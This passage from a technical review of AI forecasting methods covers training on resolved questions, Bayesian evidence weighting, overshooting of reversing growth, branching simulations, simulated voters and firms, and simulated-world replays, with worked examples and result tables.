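A more effective way to improve stated probabilities is to train a model on questions whose outcomes are known. *Future-as-Label* did this with Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions, giving the model only news from before each forecast date. The model answered each question four times, reasoning before each answer. Each answer's score was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Training then made the model more likely to produce reasoning that scored above the average of the four answers and less likely to produce reasoning that scored below it.

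Suppose the four answers are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and events like this happen 70% of the time.

| Answer | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.21 | +0.59 | +0.03 |
| 70% | −0.06 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| 80% | +0.08 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 90% | +0.19 | −0.79 | −0.10 |

When the event happens, training gives the highest reward to the most confident answer, even though 90% was too high. Over many such questions, the severe penalties for confident mistakes outweigh those gains, and answering 70% earns the highest average reward.

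The table shows the results on questions from February 2025 onward, which are later than the training questions. The calibration gap is again the average over ten bins.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration gap, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration gap, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
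| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The trained model beat one seven times its size, but before training it was a poor forecaster, hardly better than answering 50% to every question. An average calibration gap of 0.218 adds at least 0.047 to a Brier score, so better calibration may account for much of the 0.068 improvement on the Metaculus questions. A stronger model with a smaller gap would have less to gain. The researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this kind of training data.

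This training rewards the model for the probability it states after reasoning, not for how often events happen in its scenarios. It might improve the scenarios by teaching the model more about how likely things are. But the model could also become excellent at stating probabilities and still write the more likely outcome every time. Nobody seems to have compared a model's scenario counts before and after such training.

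### Weighing one piece of evidence at a time

Most forecasting bots have a model read all the news it has found and then state a probability. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits this last step into parts. It starts with a prior, which is the probability before considering any of the evidence. The prior comes from past data if possible, or else from a model that has not seen the evidence. The model then reads each item separately and judges how strongly it supports each possible outcome. Software converts these judgments into numbers and combines them using Bayes' rule.

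If the chance of a rate rise starts at 30%, the odds are 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. Suppose the model estimates that a report of fast wage growth would be twice as likely if a rise were coming than if one were not, and that a speech by the Bank's governor would be 1.5 times as likely. The odds become 0.43 × 2 × 1.5 = 1.29, which is a probability of 56%. Leaving out the speech gives 46%, so the speech adds 10 percentage points.

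Multiplying like this assumes each item provides separate information. If two articles report the same wage survey, using both would count the survey twice and raise the forecast to 72%. The software therefore groups items that share a source and keeps one from each group. For numerical forecasts based on past data, it also discards evidence that points to a value more than four standard deviations from the starting estimate.

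In tests with several models, LEAP did better than a single overall judgment based on the same evidence on most measures of accuracy and calibration. Some of the tasks involved finding existing information, so not all of these results are about forecasting.

Small errors could still add up. If the model makes each of ten items look 10% more favourable to a rate rise than it is, the odds end up 2.6 times too high, and a forecast that should have stayed at 30% becomes 53%. LEAP can limit this by giving each item less weight, but someone has to choose the weight.

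Like scenarios, LEAP makes it easier to see where a probability came from. An analyst who only wants to know why a forecast is high may prefer a list of ten weighted items to 200 scenarios.

### Forecasts of growth that may not last

The results so far are mostly about yes-or-no questions or ordinary numerical ones. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models do worse at forecasting quantities whose growth accelerates and may suddenly reverse, such as the number of cases in an epidemic.

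The tested models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6 and were ranked by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Each model estimated the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of a future value. The 90th percentile is the number that, by the model's estimate, the real value has a 90% chance of falling below.

#### The scoring rule

The researchers scored these forecasts with the CRPS, the numerical counterpart of the Brier score:

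$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz.$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the real value. The second term is 1 if $y \le z$ and 0 otherwise. For a single $z$, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the value be at most $z$?" The CRPS adds up these scores over all values of $z$, and a lower CRPS is better.

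Suppose two forecasters predict next month's measles cases. Both give a 30% chance of more than 1,000 cases, but one puts the 90th percentile at 3,000 and the other at 30,000. The actual count is 200. Both get a Brier score of 0.09 for the 1,000-case threshold. The CRPS also covers the thresholds between 3,000 and 30,000, so it penalises the second forecaster much more.

Scoring each percentile separately can show which part of a forecast causes the error. If the real value is below the forecast 90th percentile, the penalty is a tenth of the distance between them, which is 280 for the first forecaster and 2,980 for the second. If it is above, the penalty is nine-tenths of the distance. A very high 90th percentile is therefore a good choice only if very high values happen often enough.

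#### What the models got wrong

The main test used a strategy game in which AI players build empires. Each model read a report on a game in progress and forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury, population and territory. For the shortest forecasts, the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.67, so more capable models tended to do better. For the longest forecasts, it was −0.42, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02.

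The upper tail was responsible. When forecasts were judged on the 90th percentile alone, the correlation went from +0.78 to −0.57 for the four quantities that often fell during a game. The 10th percentile hardly changed. More capable models were better at spotting growth and extrapolated it further, so their forecasts were further off when a war or conquest ended the growth.

A game has many features that could cause such a pattern, so the researchers simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. The models saw 60 steps of growth and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. At that range, small differences in how a model extends a trend become very large. Cases growing by 5% per step would double in about 14 steps and reach 28,000 times their starting level after 210. For comparison, the researchers also made series that grew in a straight line before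 a similar fall.

| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, longest forecasts | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a similar fall | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
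| Recent US influenza | +0.14 |

The problem therefore required both accelerating growth and a sudden fall. Influenza didn't show the pattern, probably because even its worst outbreaks rose and fell less sharply.

The COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series are weaker evidence because Merrill and colleagues chose them knowing that the growth had ended. The measles data are stronger evidence because they include every usable season from 1928 to 1962, regardless of severity, for a total of 1,339 seasons across the states. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 16 and 20 weeks ahead.

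Merrill and colleagues also compared Meta's Llama 3.1 at two sizes, before and after post-training. Greater size and post-training each made the long forecasts of simulated epidemics worse. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of the series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

Most of these tests gave the models numbers without saying what they measured, which seems to put models that have learned a lot about epidemics at a disadvantage. Naming the subject helped in some cases. For COVID-19, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39, but that prompt also gave the country and the start date, so the improvement may reflect leakage of the pandemic's course from the training data rather than better judgment. Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models correctly identified the crisis 46 times out of 48 when asked directly.

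In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that Brazil's hyperinflation of the late 1980s "could also stabilize (currency reform)", but its median forecast still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high.

#### Why yes-or-no scores missed it

On yes-or-no questions about the same games, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. The researchers also converted the models' percentile forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts at a single threshold. For the four quantities that often fell, the correlation was +0.50 using the Brier score, but −0.50 using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for the same forecasts. The signs differ because a Brier score can't exceed 1, however far the forecast's upper tail is from the truth.

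The CRPS result also calls for caution because, without such a limit, a few absurdly high forecasts can dominate a model's average. A model might do well on most series and still rank near the bottom. Someone who cares about typical seasons could reasonably prefer that model, but the absurd forecasts would matter more to a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare.

Metaculus found nothing like this in spring 2026. The bot team scored 3.47 points better than the professionals on the few numerical questions. But most such questions don't involve runaway growth, and Metaculus sets upper and lower limits for each answer and rejects forecasts that fall almost entirely outside them, so the kind of error Merrill and colleagues describe would rarely show up there. It's also unclear whether the newest models still make this error, since several generations have appeared since Claude Opus 4.6.

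#### Whether scenarios would have the same fault

Merrill and colleagues asked for percentiles rather than scenarios, so any conclusion about scenarios is an inference. If a model predicts continued growth because it has learned to follow trends closely, it may well continue the trend in its scenarios too. A set of 200 scenarios about a measles outbreak would then contain too many enormous epidemics. The share with more than 100,000 cases could be far too high even if the share with more than 1,000 were about right.

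Writing stories could also help. To write that cases doubled for the fifteenth time, a model has to describe a state in which almost everyone has measles, and it might then write that the outbreak has run out of people to infect. The model that mentioned currency reform and then dismissed it might include the reform in some of 200 stories. Whether it would do so often enough depends on how the stories are sampled, and a model that always writes the likelier ending would never include it.

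A forecaster can check for the fault by having every scenario end with a number and scoring those numbers with the CRPS, as well as counting how many pass a threshold. It may be worth testing base models too, since post-training made Llama's long-range forecasts worse. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* and most other tests of stated probabilities use yes-or-no questions, so good results on them are weak evidence of how well a model will do on a question such as whether an outbreak will exceed 100,000 cases.

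## Tests of forecasts made by simulating futures

A direct test of scenario counting would have one model forecast the same questions twice, once by counting its scenarios and once by stating a probability, and would then score both sets of forecasts. Researchers have come close to this, but most of their systems either count something other than futures, such as simulated voters, or simulate a single future and then state a probability.

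### Branching timelines

The closest test used WorldFork, software that splits a simulated event into weighted timelines. Wen and Gui ran it on 24 past events after masking the descriptions to reduce leaks.

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| WorldFork without branching | 0.282 | 0.725 |
| WorldFork with branching | 0.214 | 0.581 |
| Equal blend of WorldFork and a direct forecast | 0.205 | – |
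| Answering 50% every time | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The baseline of 0.282 appears to come from WorldFork itself, run with timelines that never split. The comparison therefore measures the effect of branching, not the effect of simulating futures instead of asking for a probability. The baseline was also easy to beat, since its forecasts were worse than answering 50% to every question.

Branching gave the better forecast for 17 of the 24 events. If branching made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen 6.4% of the time (p = 0.064). Wen and Gui also resampled the events to calculate an interval for the average gain, and the interval includes zero. They tried several comparisons, which makes a lucky result more likely, and they call the numbers descriptive evidence.

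The more important question is how the direct forecast did by itself. The blend's score gives a partial answer, through the formula for the squared error of an equal blend. If $D$ is the mean squared difference between WorldFork's forecasts and the direct ones, the direct forecast's Brier score must have been

$$2 \times 0.205 - 0.214 + \frac{D}{2} = 0.196 + \frac{D}{2}.$$

If the two forecasts typically differed by 10 percentage points, the direct forecast scored about 0.201, better than both WorldFork and the blend. If they differed by 19 points, it tied with WorldFork at 0.214. If they differed by 30 points, it scored 0.241, clearly worse than WorldFork. The results therefore don't show whether simulation is better or worse than asking for a forecast directly.

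WorldFork also doesn't count timelines equally. According to its documentation page *Reporting*, the forecast comes from the weight of the timelines that end in "yes". One fallback procedure splits the weight of unsettled timelines evenly between "yes" and "no". If 10% of the weight is on "yes", 50% on "no" and 40% on unsettled timelines, the forecast is 30%. This moves forecasts toward 50%, which could improve an overconfident system's score even if its timelines contained no useful information.

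There can be few timelines. One published version of the code, by Wen and Gui, makes six branches at the first split by default, and some of those split again. A share calculated from six independent, equally weighted timelines has a standard error of up to 20 percentage points. A run takes about 11 minutes and costs about $2, so a test on 1,000 events would cost roughly $2,000. That seems reasonable for finding out whether the gain is real, especially if the test also reported the direct forecast's score.

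### Drawing futures from rated factors

*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), an older system, also draws many possible futures, but it draws them using the model's explicit ratings of likelihood. It was designed to help people make decisions, such as which crop a farmer should plant. The model names factors that could affect the result, lists a few possible values for each, and rates every value on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Software converts the ratings into numbers, rescales them so that each factor's probabilities sum to one, and picks a value for each factor at random using these probabilities.

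Suppose the model rates a normal summer "likely" and a drought "unlikely", and the software converts these to 4 and 2. A drought then has a probability of 2/6, or 33%, and appears in about a third of the sampled futures. The software can't default to the likelier outcome, as GPT-4o did in the tests of repeated short answers. But counting the droughts would be pointless, because the count only estimates the 33% that the software already used.

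The samples are useful when a decision depends on several factors at once. The model ranks batches of possible results, such as planting avocados in a dry year with high prices. The software uses these rankings to estimate how good each result would be, then recommends the action whose results have the best average.

The method assumes that the factors are independent. If droughts and high crop prices each have a 30% chance and always occur together, they should appear together in 30% of the futures, but independent draws would combine them in only 9%. A written scenario could avoid this mistake, because the model writes about prices after it has written about the drought.

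Liu, Fu and colleagues report that DeLLMa made decisions up to 40% more accurately than competing methods, including asking the model directly. They also report that its forecasts of individual factors were well calibrated. But a farmer can choose the right crop even with badly wrong probabilities, so the accuracy of DeLLMa's decisions is only indirect evidence about its forecasting. The models are also two years out of date.

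### Simulated people

Other systems simulate many people instead of many futures, and the two kinds of count are easy to confuse. If 52% of simulated voters choose a candidate in a two-way race, that is a forecast of a 52% vote share, not a 52% chance of winning. If such forecasts typically miss by 3 points, the candidate's chance of winning is about 75%. To find that chance by counting, a forecaster would have to simulate the whole election many times under different circumstances and see how often the candidate wins.

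MiroFish is an open-source program that forecasts events by simulating a society of language-model agents. In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) compared it with the model it runs on, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, used alone. They used five real news stories, including the dispute over banning TikTok in the United States and President Trump's tariffs, and changed the names and dates to stop the models from recognising them. They cut each story off at 25 points and asked what happened next, using 25,364 yes-or-no questions and about 3,100 questions about dates.

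| System | Probabilities | Dates | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, plain | 64.3 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
| Doubao with MiroFish | 63.7 | 62.4 | 63.1 |
| Doubao with AutoGen (agents debate) | 58.5 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.5, plain | 75.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 |

The scores run from 0 to 100, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question earns a score of 50 for probabilities. The simulation barely changed the scores, but switching to a better model added more than 11 points.

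The probability score is 100 minus the weighted average gap, in percentage points, between forecast and outcome. Unlike the Brier score, it rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect 58 points for answering 70% and 70 points for answering 100%. A system that always picked the more likely outcome would therefore score well. Wang, Bian and colleagues rescored the plain models with the Brier and logarithmic scores and found the same ranking, but MiroFish's result uses the original probability score.

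Each system answered each question once, at temperature 0, so the test did not evaluate running the simulation 200 times and counting the outcomes.

#### Simulated households and firms

*SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used simulated people to estimate official economic figures. In one case, language models played the purchasing managers of 300 invented American manufacturers. Each month, the simulated managers reported whether orders, production, employment, deliveries and stocks had improved, stayed the same or worsened. The software combined their answers into an estimate of the Purchasing Managers' Index, using the real survey's method.

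The table covers the 32 months after the model's stated knowledge cutoff.

| Forecast | Average error | Correct direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated firms | 0.892 | 58.6% |
| Last month's value | 0.894 | – |
| Market consensus | 0.922 | 51.7% |

An advantage of 0.002 index points over last month's value is negligible. The two percentages for direction would correspond to 17 and 15 correct calls out of 29, a difference of only two months. In an earlier test period, from January 2022 to October 2023, the simulated firms did worse than the consensus on both measures.

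A larger simulation used GPT-4o to estimate consumer confidence. The model gave the probability of each survey answer for 5,000 simulated households, which the software expanded to 250,000. For the United States, the average error between January 2020 and March 2026 was 3.45 points, lower than that of any of 12 statistical methods. Over the next three months, which the researchers treat as after the model's knowledge cutoff, the average error was 2.74 points, compared with 3.53 for the best alternative, but three months is too short a period to establish much.

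The software produced these figures by blending the households' answers with the previous month's official index. In a separate test, removing that step nearly doubled the average error, from 1.36 to 2.53.

In a third case, researchers simulated 600 consumers buying cars in Germany and used the real registration figures to adjust the simulated brand shares. The adjusted shares came within half a percentage point of the real ones on average, but the researchers acknowledge that this result doesn't measure forecasting.

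#### Simulated voters

Researchers can use elections to compare simulating voters with asking a model for the vote shares. They have most often used the 2024 American presidential election. *FlockVote* (2025) reports a map that matched the result in every state except Nevada, where the simulated Democrats won by 0.17%. This match is less impressive because most American states are easy to predict (copying the 2020 map would have missed only six) and because the paper appeared a year after the election.

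*General Decision Models* (2026) simulated voters with models that output the probability of each choice without writing any text. The models predicted state winners about as well as an earlier simulation in which GPT-4o mini wrote each vote, but they misestimated the vote shares. When the voters had only demographic descriptions, every wrong prediction gave Kamala Harris a state that Donald Trump won. These errors occurred even with thousands of simulated voters per state, so adding more could not have fixed them.

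Adding detail can make the error worse. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of voters and then cast their votes. The more of each description the model wrote, the further left the electorate moved, until every state voted Democratic. The same bias also appeared when one model wrote the descriptions and another voted. A forecaster who asks for more detailed scenarios should check whether the detail changes the count.

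In *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*, Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024) asked a model directly for each candidate's vote share in each state, instead of simulating individual voters. The model answered with a single number, and they read the probability of every possible number from its token probabilities. The average error was under half a percentage point for the 2020 election, which the model had learned about in training. In the paper, which is dated the day before the 2024 election, they gave Harris a 95% chance of winning, but she lost.

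The forecast treated each state's result as independent of the others, which would make almost any forecast overconfident, although one miss can't prove that 95% was too high. If a candidate has a 60% chance in each of nine equally important states, the chance of winning most of them is 73% when the results are independent, but only 60% when the states all move together. Real polling errors tend to go the same way in similar states. Scenarios that each describe a whole election could capture this, since one scandal could cost a candidate several states in the same scenario.

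Both approaches leaned toward Harris, so the lean may come from what the models learned rather than from the simulation. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) comes closer to comparing the two methods. It measured the errors of simulated voters and direct answers against the result of the 2021 Czech parliamentary election. The errors of GPT-4o's simulated voters were within the range of errors in late opinion polls. But the models' training data extended past the election, so even a clear difference between the methods would not have shown which is better at forecasting.

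### Simulating one step at a time

A long scenario depends on many intermediate events, and a mistake in an early one can make everything after it wrong. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect simultaneously. Language models had to predict the next board position. The researchers fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on recorded games and tested two versions of GPT-6 without further training.

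The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B got the whole board right 65% of the time when it had every player's orders, and GPT-6-Sol did so 41% of the time. When the models had only one player's orders, these figures fell to 21% and 8%. Larger models and more of the game's history helped little. In the rounds where players interacted most, no model did better than applying the known player's orders and assuming everyone else did nothing.

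The researchers then had the models predict five steps in a row. The models started each step from the true board in one version and from their own previous prediction in the other. The table shows a score for how many units the models placed correctly at the fifth step, where 100 is perfect.

| Model | All orders, true board | All orders, own prediction | One player's orders, true board | One player's orders, own prediction |
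|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 97.9 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 55.4 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 96.4 | 83.4 | 86.6 | 53.9 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 91.7 | 65.7 | 85.9 | 52.8 |

These drops have two causes. When the model has all the orders, the rules determine every board, so the fall from 96.4 to 83.4 comes entirely from GPT-6-Sol's accumulated errors. When it has only one player's orders, much of the future is uncertain, and even a perfect sampler would often place units differently from the one game that people played. These mismatches harm a count only if they push many scenarios in the same direction.

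The study also had an agent play games against simulated opponents, and counted it as successful if it had not lost ground after ten rounds. When the opponents' orders were not provided, the agent succeeded more often in games simulated by GPT-6-Sol and the fine-tuned models than in the real game. The share of successes across simulated games, which is similar to a scenario count, was therefore too optimistic. Ni and colleagues recommend that planners consider a range of possible moves by the other players instead of one prediction. If a model has an independent 70% chance of guessing each of six opponents' moves correctly, it has only a 12% chance of getting all six right.

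They also compared step-by-step simulation with a direct forecast, using prices on Polymarket. The task was to predict whether a price would rise, fall or stay the same over 24 hours, given only one trader's orders.

| Model | Direct forecast | Hour by hour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 58.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 43.2% | 56.8% |

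The hourly simulations received each hour's real trading activity as they ran, which no forecaster would have. Even with that help, the fine-tuned models forecast worse by simulation than directly. With it, GPT-6-Sol did slightly better by simulation and GPT-6-Luna did much better.

*Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) forecasts market prices without simulating individual people. It trains one model to predict how a price responds to a given news event, and another to estimate which event is likely to drive the change. The forecast is an average over the events, weighted by those estimates, much like a forecast from weighted branches. On the prediction market Kalshi, the system predicted price directions 4% more accurately than baselines such as GPT-5.5. But the candidate events come from real news, so the system forecasts reactions to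 events, not the events themselves.

### Scoring the spread of simulated numbers

Simulations that end in a number allow a stricter test than yes-or-no endings, because a forecaster can score the spread of the numbers as well as their average. For simulated values $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a real value $y$, the CRPS is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |x_i - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_i\sum_j |x_i - x_j|.$$

The first term is the scenarios' average distance from the real value, and the second lowers the score as the scenarios spread out. Lower scores are better. Suppose four scenarios put British growth at 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.7% and 0.9%, and it turns out to be 0.5%. The score is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If all four had said 0.7%, the score would be 0.2. But if growth had been 0.7%, the four identical scenarios would have scored a perfect 0 and the varied ones 0.05. Over many questions, scenarios score best when their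 spread matches the real uncertainty.

Forecasters of numerical series already simulate futures, as in Dai and colleagues' tests of TimePrism and competing methods. But those methods learn from long records of the series itself, so their results provide little evidence about stories that a chatbot writes from a news summary.

In the Polymarket test, the language models output a price change and its uncertainty instead of sampling many paths. For one-hour forecasts with one trader's orders, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B had a CRPS of 0.32 cents, about the same as a conventional statistical model's 0.31. GPT-6-Sol scored 0.47, worse than the 0.37 for predicting no price change.

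### Worlds that can run again

Each real event happens only once, which limits every test that uses real events. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using three simulated worlds: Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity; FreeCiv, a strategy game about rival civilisations; and Starsim, a model of epidemics. They run a world up to a certain point, save it, and write a report on its state and history. The software then plays the world forward from that point 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city has a flood in 300 of the 1,000 replays, the estimated chance of a flood is 30%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

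This makes it possible to judge a single forecast. If the event happens in 30% of the replays and a model forecasts 40%, its squared error is (0.40 − 0.30)² = 0.01. With one real outcome, the same forecast would have a Brier score of 0.36 if the event happened and 0.16 if it didn't, and a reader couldn't tell from either score that the right answer was 30%.

Lee and colleagues gave the reports to 24 models and asked for probabilities, mostly with little reasoning. In Micropolis, 17 of the models beat a simple base rate taken from other cities on events with a chance between 5% and 95%. All 24 overestimated rare events, with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30% across the models for events with an average chance of 1.5%. In FreeCiv, no model beat the base rate from other games on events with a chance in that same 5% to 95% range, but nine beat it on rarer events.

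The replays can also test conditional forecasts. After each FreeCiv forecast, the researchers revealed one true fact about what happened later and asked again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than 5 points, the models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount.

When the models forecast FreeCiv quantities 150 turns ahead, the real values exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 56% of the time, when this should happen at most 25% of the time. For historical measles cases 20 weeks ahead, it happened 82% of the time. These results are compatible with the finding that capable models overestimate quantities whose growth suddenly reverses, because a model can be slightly too low in most seasons and far too high in a few.

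#### How replays could test scenario counting

Lee and colleagues scored stated forecasts, and nobody seems to have used such replays to test counted scenarios yet.

1. Give a model the report on a saved world and have it write 200 scenarios, each in a fresh chat and each ending with the figures needed to settle the questions.
2. Mark the scenarios and calculate the share in which each event happens.
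3. Give the same model the same report and ask for the probability of each event.
4. Compare both numbers with the share of replays in which the event happens.

The comparison would separate problems that real outcomes mix together. Suppose an event happens in 30% of the replays and the model states 35%.

| Share of scenarios with the event | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| About 35% | The scenarios match the model's stated belief, which is slightly wrong |
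| Close to 0% | The model nearly always writes the likelier outcome |
| About 56% | The model is about three times as likely to write a future if the event happens in it |

The same pattern across hundreds of events would establish any of these, but one event wouldn't. Disasters in Micropolis would be a good test of whether models write too many dramatic events, because the replays show how often fires and floods happen there.

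Researchers could also use one set of scenarios to answer many questions. The Micropolis test includes 100 yes-or-no questions about each of 30 saved cities, so 200 scenarios per city, or 6,000 in total, would cover all 3,000 questions. Researchers could then check whether events occur together in the scenarios as often as they do in the replays. But 200 scenarios would contain only about three examples of an event with a 1.5% chance, even if the model sampled perfectly.

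The replays start from the complete saved world, but a model is given only the written report, so even a perfect forecaster might miss the replay frequencies. This affects counts and stated probabilities alike, so the two can still be compared fairly. It is less clear whether the method that forecasts better in a game would also do better on real events. A model might write about a FreeCiv civilisation as if it were ancient Rome, or know a game's rules better than it knows the British economy.

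Replays could also be useful for training, because a simulator can produce a thousand outcomes for a situation that had only one in real history. Lee and colleagues suggest training forecasters in simulated worlds, but note that nobody knows whether the skill would transfer to real forecasts.
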